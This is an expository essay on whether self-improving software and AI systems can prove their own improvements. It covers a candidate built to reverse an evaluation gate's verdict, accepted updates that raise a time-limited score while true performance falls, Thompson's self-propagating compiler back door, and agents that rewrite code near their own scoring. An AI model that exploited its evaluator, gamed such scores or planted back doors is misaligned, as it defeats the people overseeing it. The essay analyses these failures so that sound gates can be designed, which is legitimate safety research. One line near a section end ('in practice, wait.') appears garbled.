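Suppose that every fast search_M had a proof of its speed. We could then find out whether any program M halts by alternating between running M and checking all possible proofs, in order of length, for one that search_M takes logarithmic time. If M halts, the run ends. If M never halts, search_M is fast and its proof eventually turns up. A sound system contains no false proofs, so this procedure would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Some fast searches therefore have no proof. There must be infinitely many of them, since we could list any finite number in the procedure as exceptions.

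*Why the Concept of Computational Complexity is Hard for Verifiable Mathematics* (Hromkovič, 2015) gives the general construction. A combined algorithm runs M for a while, then chooses between two algorithms that solve the same problem at different speeds, depending on whether M has halted. Hromkovič concludes that infinitely many algorithms run in polynomial time but cannot be proved to do so. If the two original algorithms are provably correct, the combined one is too, so its speed can be the only property that lacks a proof.

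If search_M is slow, this can always be proved, because M halts and a record of its run shows that it does. Proving that search_M is fast requires showing that M runs forever, which no finite record of a run can show.

How hard this is depends on M. Suppose M searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy xᵏ + yᵏ = zᵏ with k greater than 2, and halts if it finds any. By Fermat's Last Theorem, there are none, so M never halts and search_M is fast. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, and a gate that received this search in 1990 would have had to reject it for lack of a proof.

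Now let M go through all proofs from the gate's axioms and halt if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, M never halts and search_M is fast. But proving from these axioms that search_M is fast would also prove that the axioms are consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The designer could add the consistency of the old axioms as a new axiom, and the gate could then accept search_M. But the same construction would then produce another search whose speed the enlarged set of axioms could not prove.

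### Why Rice's theorem is not enough

Rice's theorem concerns the function that a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. No program can decide for every program whether its function has a given property, unless the property is trivial, which means that all computable functions have it or none does. Returning the same results as linear search is a nontrivial property, so the theorem rules out a general test for the first of the five claims in "this change is an improvement".

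Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a general test for the second claim, that the new version takes fewer steps, because the number of steps isn't a property of the function a program computes. Linear search and binary search compute the same function on a sorted list without duplicates, but they take different numbers of steps. Some questions about running time are easy. The LessWrong article *Rice's theorem* gives the example of whether a program halts within five steps, which anyone can settle by running it for five steps.

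Efficiency therefore needs its own argument, like the one about search_M. *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (Asperti, 2008) gives a general one. It treats two programs as alike only if they compute the same function and their resource use grows at a similar rate. No program can decide a non-trivial property that is always the same for alike programs, such as whether they run in polynomial time. No program can even answer yes for exactly the programs that run in polynomial time, even if it may run forever on the others. A search through all proofs could do this if every polynomial-time program had a proof of its speed, so Asperti's result also implies that some have none.

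Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, extended this to a wider class of program properties. They also showed that, under their conditions, any check that always finishes and never rejects a program with the property must accept infinitely many programs without it. Such a check for speed would accept every fast program, but also infinitely many slow ones.

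### A candidate that reverses the gate's verdict

The results so far hold even if nobody is trying to defeat the gate. Moser and colleagues describe a candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it.

They use a very simple score J. A program scores 1 if it halts on the input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise scores 0. The present program p outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate q contains a copy of the gate V and a description of its own text. On the input 0, it runs the gate on itself:

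- If V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0. Its score is 0, and the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement.
- If V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1. Its score is 1, and the gate has rejected an improvement.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way. The argument works for every gate that always finishes, so no such gate is both sound and complete.

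The same trick works for speed. A candidate search could run the gate on itself, then use linear search if the gate accepts it and binary search if the gate rejects it. Running the gate takes the same number of steps for every list, so on long lists the running time depends mainly on which search the candidate uses.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. It adds an explicit candidate, which they present as the formal counterpart of a proposer that learns to exploit its evaluator. Their second theorem shows that the gate fails even at the easier task of picking any one improvement from a list of proposals when the list contains one, and even if it can read the code of the program that produces the list. That program puts a single self-referring candidate first and fills the rest of the list with copies of p. The candidate outputs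 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if not, so the gate either picks a program that is no better than p or misses the only improvement.

Adding randomness to the gate does not help. Suppose a gate flips ten coins and is wrong about any candidate with probability at most one third. An ordinary program can run the gate on all 1,024 sequences of flips and accept the candidate if at least half of them lead to acceptance. This program would be a gate that uses no randomness and is always right, which the first theorem rules out. The proof covers any number of coins, as long as the gate finishes on every sequence.

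Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. A proposer may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. The theorems apply only to gates that are programs, so it remains open whether human reviewers do any better.

### Limits on time and proposals

A gate can regain both guarantees by checking for a narrower kind of improvement. Moser and colleagues give each candidate a fixed number of steps, T, and count only results that arrive in time. They also limit the number of candidates and the time for producing each one. The gate then runs every candidate for up to T steps and picks the first that scores higher than the present program. Any program it picks raises the time-limited score, and it always finds such a program if the list contains one.

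The self-referring candidate scores 0 under these rules because it runs the whole gate as part of its own code and cannot finish in time. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the gate may use up to 1,000 steps on each proposal, so it needs more than 1,000 steps in total.

The searches built from M also become easy to judge once we limit the length of the list. On lists of up to a million records, search_M runs M for at most 19 steps, and the gate can do the same. If M has not halted by then, search_M uses binary search on every list within the limit. If M halts after 12 steps, search_M uses linear search on every list of 4,096 records or more, and the gate can reject it. The halting problem matters only if the gate must give an answer for lists of every length, as an asymptotic bound does.

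### Five accepted updates that make a system worse

The regained guarantees apply to the time-limited score, which can rise repeatedly while the system becomes worse at its actual job. Moser and colleagues construct an example that works for any even number of tasks. With ten tasks, the original program solves all ten, but none within the gate's time limit. Each update lets the program solve one more task within the limit but makes it fail on another that it used to solve slowly.

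| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| After update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Judged by its own score, which rises from 0 to 5, the gate correctly accepts all five updates, but the true score falls from 10 to 5. This happens even though no candidate refers to itself and nobody is trying to deceive the gate.

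Something similar could happen to the customer lookup. Suppose the system serves ten companies, each with an unsorted list so long that linear search always exceeds the time limit. An update sorts one company's list and installs binary search for it, but deletes another company's list to make room for the sorted copy. The gate counts one more lookup that finishes in time and no loss, because the other company's lookups were already failing the test.

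Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the time limit short for routine decisions and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much longer limit. With a long enough limit, the original program scores 10 and the latest one 5. The system can undo this loss only if it has kept the earlier versions. It is an open question how quickly such losses can build up when the proposer adapts to the schedule of these checks.

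Requiring functional equivalence would have stopped the decline at the first update, because the new program gives a wrong answer where the old one gave a right one. The example is therefore evidence against gates that rely on a time-limited benchmark alone, but not against combining an equivalence proof with a speed measurement.

### What a strict gate loses

A gate that accepts only changes with a valid proof of improvement can be sound if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. Under their score, for example, changing p to q may be an improvement because p runs forever on the input 0 and q outputs 1. As with search_M, there is no general way to prove that a program runs forever.

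A gate that misses infinitely many improvements could still accept every useful change that anybody ever proposes. The system loses nothing by rejecting a search_M whose speed is unprovable, because plain binary search does the same job, has a simple proof and doesn't waste time running M. An engineer would delete the call to M whether or not M halts.

Hutter similarly argues that for well-specified problems, demanding proofs is often a rather weak restriction in practice, because people usually design an algorithm together with reasons why it works, and in many cases they can also prove a good time bound. The theorems show that no gate can handle every possible program, but they give no estimate of how often a useful change lacks a proof. When a gate rejects a useful change today, the more likely reasons are that nobody found a proof in time or that axioms about the machine and its future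 inputs are missing.

A time limit would make the speed of search_M provable but its correctness unprovable. We could stop search_M after, say, 100 log₂ n + 100 steps and report "absent" if it has not finished. This program is provably fast for every M, but if M halts, the limit will cut off the scan of a very long list, and the program will report some records as absent when they are there. Its correctness therefore depends on whether M halts. If the program instead switches to binary search when time runs out, both properties are provable, because a provably fast method is already available.

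A designer can also restrict the language in which the proposer writes. If every loop has to halve the range of remaining records, and each pass may do only a fixed amount of work, every program in the language takes logarithmic time and the gate can confirm this by inspecting the code. In a less artificial example from Gajser's results, a program can decide whether a single-tape Turing machine always stays within a given limit of C × n + D steps, but no program can decide this for machines with several tapes. However, a restricted language excludes some good programs, including some that would have had easy proofs.

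For most systems, giving up completeness seems much better than giving up soundness. If a system misses an improvement, it keeps a program that already works, and a later proposal may achieve the same gain with a proof. Accepting a harmful change, however, may damage the checker that would have to detect the next one. The balance could differ for a system that has to adapt quickly, since rejecting a repair leaves it with a fault.

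### Problems with no fastest program

Comparison search through a million records needs at least 20 comparisons in the worst case, so a system that reaches 20 can stop trying to lower that number. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem of 1967 shows that some problems have no such stopping point, because for every program that solves one of them, another solves it much faster.

*Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) states the theorem in this form: there is a function f such that, if any program computes f in time T(n), another computes it in time O(log T(n)). If a program needs 2 to the power 1,000,000 steps for some very long input, the faster program may need only a fixed multiple of 1,000,000. An even faster program exists for that one, and so on without end. Each program is faster only from some input length on, so the time for any one input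 does not shrink forever. The lecture notes *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) add that the theorem also holds for computable functions that grow more slowly than the logarithm, which gives even larger speed-ups.

Hutter notes that the programs in this sequence get longer and that no algorithm can generate the sequence, so a self-improving system could not simply work through them. His own method, described earlier, avoids the problem because its speed is measured only against programs that have the required proofs. Requiring proofs thus gives the system a target that the problem alone does not provide.

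Blum's examples are artificial. According to *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), it is commonly believed that no natural problem behaves like this and that natural problems generally have an asymptotically optimal algorithm. However, *Speedup for Natural Problems and Noncomputability* (2009) reports that some researchers suspect a milder form, in which algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and matrices can always be made slightly faster. For matrices, there is already a proof that every formula of one widely used type can be improved on by another. If the suspicion is right, a system that keeps improving its matrix multiplication will never reach a final version, although the later gains may appear only on matrices far larger than any it will multiply.

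## Proof across generations of a self-improving system

A compiler translates human-written source code into machine code. It can also translate its own source code, and for decades engineers have used compilers to produce better versions of the same compilers. If somebody has proved the compiler correct, that theorem covers every successor.

The theorem is that the compiler preserves behaviour, meaning that the machine code it produces from any program gives the same outputs as that program for the same inputs. Let C be the compiler's source code and M₀ a machine-code version of it. Running M₀ on C produces a new version, M₁. The theorem holds for every program, including C, so M₁ behaves as C does and is a correct compiler. M₁ then produces a correct M₂, and by induction every later generation is correct. Chlipala (2026), in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, notes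 that the first proof takes specialised mathematics about programming languages, while the later steps need only the theorem.

All generations depend on the same theorem and the same assumptions, so if these hold, the thousandth compiler is as reliable as the first. With a gate that is right about each change 99.9 per cent of the time, errors accumulate over the generations.

Repeating the step does not keep making the compiler better, though. If an older, poorer compiler produced M₀, M₁ may be much faster than M₀ because it benefits from the optimisations in C. But M₀ and M₁ compute the same function, so if compilation is deterministic, both produce the same machine code from C, and M₂ is identical to M₁. A further gain requires a change to C, which needs its own proof. For example, if the compiler looks up variable names by linear search, a programmer who substitutes binary search must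 prove that both return the same entry, and the old theorem then covers the rest.

### Verified compilers that compile themselves

Few compilers achieve verified self-compilation. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, translates C but is written in the language of Coq, now called Rocq. Fiat Cryptography translates a subset of Coq's language that is too small for writing a compiler. Chlipala, who works on Fiat Cryptography, calls CakeML probably the most prominent compiler that does achieve it.

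CakeML compiles a dialect of the programming language ML. Its developers defined the compiler as a set of functions in the proof assistant HOL4, then generated CakeML source code with a proof that the code computes the same functions. They ran the compiler on this source code inside HOL4, where every step of the computation is also a step of a proof. This produced a theorem about one specific piece of machine code, so nobody has to assume that M₀ matches C.

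Chlipala proposes a harder version as a research problem. His compiler would compile itself, search through many alternative programs in parallel, and meet formal requirements beyond correct output. Existing verified compilers do little searching and make little use of parallel processing. If the search has a time limit, the process can continue past M₂, because a faster compiler can examine more alternatives within the limit and may find a faster version of itself.

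### What a correct compiler may still leak

Chlipala warns that a program can misbehave and still meet its specification if the specification permits several answers. The specification of the customer lookup, for example, permits either position when a list contains the target twice. A malicious lookup could return the first match if another customer's account is overdrawn and the second if it isn't. Each answer would meet the specification but reveal one bit of the other customer's data.

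A compiler has far more freedom, because every source program has many correct translations. If a server compiles confidential programs for several companies, it could encode one company's code in the instructions it chooses for another's program. Permitting only one translation of each program would prevent this, but it would also forbid the new optimisations that self-improvement is meant to produce.

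Timing can leak information even when there is only one correct answer. Linear search takes longer to find a later record, so anyone who can time a lookup learns roughly where the record is. Fixing the total time may not stop the leak. Chlipala describes two runs that give the same answer in the same time but write to memory on different schedules, which a spy's program on the same cloud server might be able to observe.

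His remedy is to define a menu of safe, deterministic behaviours and let the system choose one of them, once, without looking at anything secret. For the lookup, the menu might be "always return the first match" and "always return the last match". He reports using a similar approach to prove that compilers introduce no timing leaks. He also imagines a menu on which every item respects human rights, but the method works only where somebody can write the menu down, and nobody has a formal definition of respecting human rights.

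### Thompson's back door

The induction needs a correct first compiler. Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 Turing Award lecture what can happen without one. An attacker proceeds like this:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that, when it compiles a compiler, it adds both of these changes.
3. Compile the altered compiler and install the result everywhere.
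4. Restore the compiler's original source code.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but the installed compiler still adds the password. A suspicious administrator who recompiles everything from clean source has to use the installed compiler, which puts both changes back. The back door passes from each generation to the next by the same induction that would have preserved correctness. Chlipala points out that an analyst can find it only in the machine code.

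A correct proof about C would not rule out the back door, because the installed program isn't a translation of C. A theorem about the machine code, like CakeML's, does rule it out. However, HOL4 is also a compiled program, and a compiler with a similar trick for HOL4 could make it accept a false theorem.

The equality of M₂ and M₁ suggests a test, which David A. Wheeler developed under the name diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles C with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile C again. If neither compiler contains a trick and C always gives the same output for the same input, this second result must match the suspect compiler's own translation of C bit for bit. A difference means that something is wrong. The test can miss a trick only if both compilers contain it.

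### A theorem prover that replaces its proof checker

In the compiler's case, the proof checker stays the same while another program changes, but Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa can replace its own checker. In *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) gives a practical reason for verifying a theorem prover. Programs that find and check large proofs are complicated, and 17 releases of ACL2, the prover on which he modelled Milawa, included fixes for reasoning errors between 1998 and 2009.

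Milawa starts with a simple checker, Level 1, which accepts only the primitive rules of its logic. Suppose a proof has established "A or B" and needs "B or A". Level 1 requires two further steps:

- "not A, or A", which is a basic rule of the logic.
- "B or A", which follows from the first two statements by a rule called Cut.

Level 2 accepts the change from "A or B" to "B or A" as a single step. Another rule, which moves the brackets in "(A or B) or C", replaces eight steps.

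Before Milawa installs a new checker, the current one must accept a proof of this fidelity claim:

- Whenever the new checker accepts something as a proof of a formula, a Level 1 proof of that formula exists.

The proof describes how to expand each new rule into Level 1 steps, but nobody has to carry out the expansion. Moore stresses in *Milawa* that the low-level proof only has to exist, and that the trusted checker has verified the argument that it exists.

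Davis built his prover in eleven levels because a single Level 1 proof for the whole prover would have been far too large for his computers. Level 1 checked the proof for Level 2, Level 2 checked the proof for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11, which can apply a whole series of proof-finding methods in one step. Davis used Level 11 to find these fidelity proofs, then translated the proof for each level into a form that the level below could check. This way he did not have to trust the finished prover to certify itself, which he compares to asking someone whether they ever lie. The complete chain contains 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 gigabytes.

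Davis measured the benefit by checking the same two lemmas at different levels:

| Level | What it adds | Seconds to check the smaller lemma | Seconds to check the larger lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | primitive rules only | 11,440 | proof too large to build |
| 2 | simple rules for "and", "or" and "not" | 2,968 | 31,451 |
| 4 | groundwork for later levels | 433 | 2,816 |
| 5 | reasoning from recorded equalities | 408 | 3,120 |
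| 9 | rewriting with unconditional rules | 50 | 440 |
| 10 | rewriting with conditional rules | 12.8 | 457 |
| 11 | all remaining methods | 12.6 | 163 |

For the smaller lemma, Level 11 is about 900 times as fast as Level 1. Checking the whole chain took 19 hours on Davis's fastest system, so the time saved on about six lemmas of this size would make up for it, not counting the work of writing the proofs. But the larger lemma took longer at Level 5 than at Level 4, and slightly longer at Level 10 than at Level 9. Davis did not make sure he had the machine to himself, so the small difference may be noise.

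The fidelity claim doesn't cover speed. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, remark that installing a checker that accepts no proofs would be safe but not useful. Milawa could prove nothing more after such a switch. The switch command therefore protects the truth of future theorems but doesn't test whether a new checker is an improvement, so a person has to decide which checkers are worth installing.

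### What Milawa's first level rests on

Anyone who relies on Level 11 has to trust that Level 1's logic is sound, that its program follows that logic, and that the computer runs the program correctly. In 2009 Davis supported the first two with a written argument and a program simple enough for people to inspect. For the third, he checked the whole chain with several implementations of the programming language Lisp on four computers. Of the 18 combinations, 11 finished, the slowest after 13 days, and the other seven crashed or ran out of memory. None rejected a proof as invalid. These repeated runs are similar to Wheeler's test in that both rely on unrelated systems being unlikely to share the same fault.

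Davis and Myreen later proved all three properties in HOL4. They wrote a new Lisp system, Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code, because ordinary Lisp systems are much larger than the 1,700-line kernel they would have to run. Their final theorem states that Milawa, running on Jitawa, never proves a false statement, whichever checkers it installs. Running the whole chain on Jitawa took five days, about eight times as long as on a fast ordinary Lisp system. Users still have to trust HOL4, the description of the processor, the processor itself and a few hundred lines of unverified code that starts Jitawa.

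This theorem is stronger than Milawa's own fidelity claims, which establish that whatever Level 11 accepts also has a Level 1 proof. HOL4 proves that whatever Level 1 accepts is true, which Milawa could not have proved about itself.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent proof system that a program can check and that includes basic arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem states:

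If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if P is provable in T, then P is true. A consistent T can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway, even though anyone who uses T presumably believes what it proves. If T proved □P → P for every P, it would also prove every P, including 0 = 1. When P is 0 = 1, the statement □P → P expresses the consistency of T, so Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of this result.

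*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the three properties of □ that lead to the theorem:

- If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- T proves □P → □□P.

The proof also needs a sentence L that refers to itself, much as a program can contain its own text. T proves that L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", written □L → P. Now suppose T proves □P → P.

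1. Since L implies □L → P, the first two properties give □L → (□□L → □P).
2. The third property gives □L → □□L, so □L → □P.
3. With the assumption □P → P, this becomes □L → P.
4. This is the sentence that L is equivalent to, so T proves L.
5. By the first property, T proves □L, and step 3 then gives P.

A designer might try to avoid the theorem by giving up one of the three properties. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, have all three and become inconsistent once self-referring sentences are allowed. It presents two alternative logics that avoid this, but an agent that uses them cannot make some of the inferences about its own beliefs that the standard logics permit.

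### The obstacle for successors

Suppose a system takes an action b only if T proves safe(b), where safe(b) means that b serves the system's goals. The system is considering installing a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. It must first prove in T that installing the successor is safe, which requires proving that everything the successor does will be safe.

Reading the successor's code shows that it takes an action b only if T proves safe(b). The old system can therefore prove that □safe(b) holds for every action the successor takes. To conclude that the action is safe, it needs

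□safe(b) → safe(b).

By Löb's theorem, T can prove that an action is safe if T proves it safe only for those actions that T can already prove safe. The old system would therefore have to prove the safety of each action in advance, including actions in unforeseen situations. But the successor is useful because it can find proofs that the old system cannot find in time.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this difficulty, now known as the Löbian obstacle. It calls an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest version of such an agent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, so by this standard the system could not justify keeping its own proof checker.

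The old system cannot prove the general statement that covers all of its successor's actions, even if each action has an easy proof. This differs from the obstacle in the previous section, where a particular program was fast but no proof of its speed existed.

Whether a change runs into the obstacle depends on what the gate demands:

| Change | What the gate asks for | Can a consistent T prove it? |
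|---|---|---|
| Binary search in the customer lookup | same position as linear search on every sorted list | yes |
| Binary search in the checker's store of lemmas | new checker accepts the same proofs as the old | yes |
| Milawa's Level 2 | everything it accepts has a Level 1 proof | yes |
| No change to the checker | everything it accepts is true | no |
| New axiom: "T is consistent" | everything the new system accepts is true | no |

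Binary search raises no problem because the claim is about lists and positions, not provability. A faster checker raises none either, as long as the gate only checks whether its results agree with those of the old one. The fifth row does raise one, because a system with a new axiom can prove theorems that T cannot, and comparing it with T does not settle whether those theorems are true. One of them concerns the speed of the search from the previous section that is fast only if the axioms are consistent. T has no proof of that speed, so the new proof cannot be expanded into a proof in T.

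### Weaker successors and stronger axioms

The most direct solution is for each successor to use a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be the basic axioms, and let each later system add the axiom that everything the previous system proves is true. Each system can then prove that the previous one is reliable. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ can accept a successor that uses T₉₉₉, which can accept one that uses T₉₉₈. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) states the general rule that an agent can prove its successor's proof system consistent only if that system is weaker than its own. This is probably what Bas Steunebrink meant when he said that systems modifying themselves by proof gradually lose trust in their successors.

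For ordinary software, the loss of strength hardly matters. The proof that binary search is correct uses none of the added axioms, so it works in T₀ as well as in T₁₀₀₀. The designer could also start with 10¹⁰⁰ levels, which take only a few lines to describe and are more than any real system would use. A more serious problem arises when two systems must approve each other. If an AI checks each new chip design and the chip runs a program that checks each new version of the AI, each would need a stronger proof system than the other.

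Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also studied a version in which all generations follow the same text. The systems prove statements about κ, an unspecified number of remaining levels. When a successor proves something about κ, its predecessor accepts the statement with κ − 1 in place of κ. No generation has to specify its level, but the goal must be one that can weaken by one step with each generation, such as "no customer record is lost during the next κ changes".

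Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, implemented a related approach in HOL4. They added an axiom that there is an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. From this they constructed a model of HOL4's logic inside HOL4. Everything that the logic proves without the new axiom is true in the model, and they showed how to carry statements from the model back to the outside. This gives a usable rule of the form "if φ is provable, then φ", which doesn't contradict Löb's theorem because it covers only proofs that don't use the new axiom. An infinite series of such axioms extends the method to systems that repeatedly replace themselves. The method relies on an assumption that no one can check, although many set theorists regard such axioms as plausible.

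### Limits on the length of proofs

Real systems never search all possible proofs, so one might hope that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for proofs of limited length. Write □ₖP for "T has a proof of P with at most k symbols". Suppose that a statement φ(k) depends on k, and T proves

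□ₖφ(k) → φ(k), for every k above some number.

Then φ(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every sufficiently large k. Again taking φ to be 0 = 1 shows that a consistent T cannot prove, for all large limits at once, that proofs within the limit are reliable.

For a single fixed length limit, T can prove that no proof of 0 = 1 fits within the limit. If the limit is 1,000 symbols, T could do this by checking every text of that length. With 64 different symbols, there are about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ such texts. Shorter arguments may exist, but a system that raises its limit with each generation needs a new proof for each new limit.

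Critch's theorem rests on four assumptions about how efficiently T handles proofs about its own proofs. One is that T can confirm a proof of length ℓ with another proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a weaker statement, that the second proof's length is at most polynomial in ℓ, and shows that this is enough for the theorem.

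How much the limit matters in practice is still an open question. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks how long the shortest proof of P can be if T proves □P → P in k symbols. If the maximum length is only a modest multiple of k, a system that can justify relying on its successor about P could have proved P itself with little more effort, so delegation by proof would save almost nothing. If the maximum length grows very quickly with k, the proof that Löb's theorem guarantees may be too long to find.

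The theorem that prevents a system from certifying its successor's proofs can also let two programs rely on each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* considers a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if k is large enough, even though each seems to wait for the other. If a short enough proof of their cooperation exists, both find it and cooperate. This implication has the form □ₖφ(k) → φ(k), where φ(k) is the statement "they cooperate", so the bounded theorem guarantees that such a proof exists.

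### Probabilities in place of proofs

A system could settle for a high probability that its successor's conclusions are true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can consistently hold nearly correct beliefs about its own probabilities. For instance, if it gives a statement a probability strictly between 0.7 and 0.8, it can be certain that the probability lies in this range. It can never know the exact value, and this small imprecision is enough to prevent the contradiction. Their argument shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but gives no practical way to compute it.

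*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* calls this a partial way round the obstacle. Its own construction requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. The acceptable risk per successor depends on the number of generations. A risk of at most 0.001 per cent for each is enough to keep the total chance of a bad successor below 1 per cent over 1,000 generations. Showing that the risk is this small takes a great deal of evidence, or a proof.

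Demski and colleagues proved some initial results for agents that maximise expected utility. They assume that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as one that behaves identically without it, so an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent makes only one decision and never has to rely on a later one.

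Demski and colleagues need a further assumption for an agent that makes one decision at a time. In one of their examples, an agent chooses a green or a red button twice, with no memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red as well, so it would gain by modifying itself to press green both times. Their theorem for such agents assumes that this situation never arises, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They also present refined versions with weaker conditions, and describe all the results as sketches.

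The assumption about outward behaviour is the greater limitation for improvements in efficiency. Linear and binary search give the same answers, and the model does not include the resources that computation uses, so an agent of this kind would have no reason either to install binary search or to refuse it.

The designer also can't make the system rely on its successors without any justification. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts a task off forever because it can always do it later. Suppose the system has to sort its records eventually, and sorting them today is slightly inconvenient. It leaves them unsorted because it reasons that its successor will sort them tomorrow. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the records are never sorted, even though the system never contradicts itself. *Embedded Agency* adds that the positive results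 so far cover only limited ways of making decisions, such as stopping as soon as an outcome is good enough.

### Keeping one proof system for good

Many engineers would say that none of this is necessary, because the designer can fix one proof system at the beginning, with its axioms, rules and definition of a valid proof. Every later component must come with a proof in this system. The compiler, the search routine and even the proof checker can then change without anyone having to prove that a new proof system is consistent.

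*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes AI agents that write proofs in Lean and may rewrite their own code, including code close to the part that computes their scores. A fixed program that the agents cannot change therefore ignores their own reports of success and rechecks each proof against the original task statement, using a trusted copy of Lean. It also rejects any submission that contains top-level commands, since an agent could use these to substitute an easier theorem. The agents can freely change how they search for proofs. A bad change can lower their score, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted as long as the fixed program and Lean are sound.

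For software with a clear specification, this seems to me the right answer in principle and in practice, wait.

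## Changes to learned models, where evidence replaces proof

A fixed proof system helps only when someone can state a change's benefit as a theorem, which nobody can do for many changes to an AI system.

A neural network computes its output from an input and its weights, a large set of numbers learned in training. If an engineer rewrites the code for this arithmetic to make it faster, the old code can serve as the specification, but the two outputs may differ because computers round. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0 and (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, so reordering a sum can change the result. The theorem therefore has to state how far the outputs may differ. It may be laborious to prove, but it fully specifies what the new code must compute.

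Suppose the customer lookup uses a small neural network to match misspelt names, and the system updates the network's weights by retraining it on last month's calls. The new network will pick a different customer for some spellings, as the retraining intended, so no one can prove that the old and new networks always agree. Nor can anyone prove that the new network will more often find the customer the caller meant, because no axiom specifies what future callers will mean. The same problem arises with new training data and with new instructions that tell an AI agent how to work.

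### What a proof can establish about a neural network

Verification tools for neural networks prove narrower statements, usually that the output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range. Many networks consist of units that compute max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A tiny network of two such units might compute

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

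Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y is at least 0 − 1 = −1. This bound is true but too loose, because the first term's minimum and the second term's maximum occur at different inputs. The same thing happened when we subtracted the bounds for linear and binary search. We can prove the claim by splitting the range at x = 1. Below 1, the second term is 0, so y cannot be negative. At 1 and above, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so y again cannot be negative.

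Each unit may require another split, and 300 units can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified networks of 300 such units for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Later tools avoid most of the splits. The 2022 edition of the field's yearly competition included an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the questions about it ranged from a change in one pixel to small changes in all of them. Leading language models are far larger, and a range of similar sentences is harder to define than a range of brightness.

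The size of a network is a smaller obstacle to judging an improvement than the limits of what can be proved about it. Suppose a network reads handwritten account numbers, and a tool proves that darkening the pixels of one particular scan by up to 1 per cent never changes the digit it reports. The theorem covers only scans very close to that one, and it doesn't establish that the digit is right. A network that always answers 7 would pass this check on every scan, much as the search that always reports "absent" met its careless specification. It is reasonable for a gate to reject new weights that fail such a check, but a pass is no evidence that they are better than the old ones.

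### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up the Gödel machine's requirement of proof because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system help. For example, an additional testing tool may help a coding agent with one setup and confuse it with another. Their system therefore tries each change out on programming tasks. It starts with a single agent, a Python program that calls a language model and can run commands and edit files. It then repeats this cycle:

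1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. High scorers have a better chance, and so do agents with few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more.
4. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, an agent that solves over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best goes on to 200 tasks.

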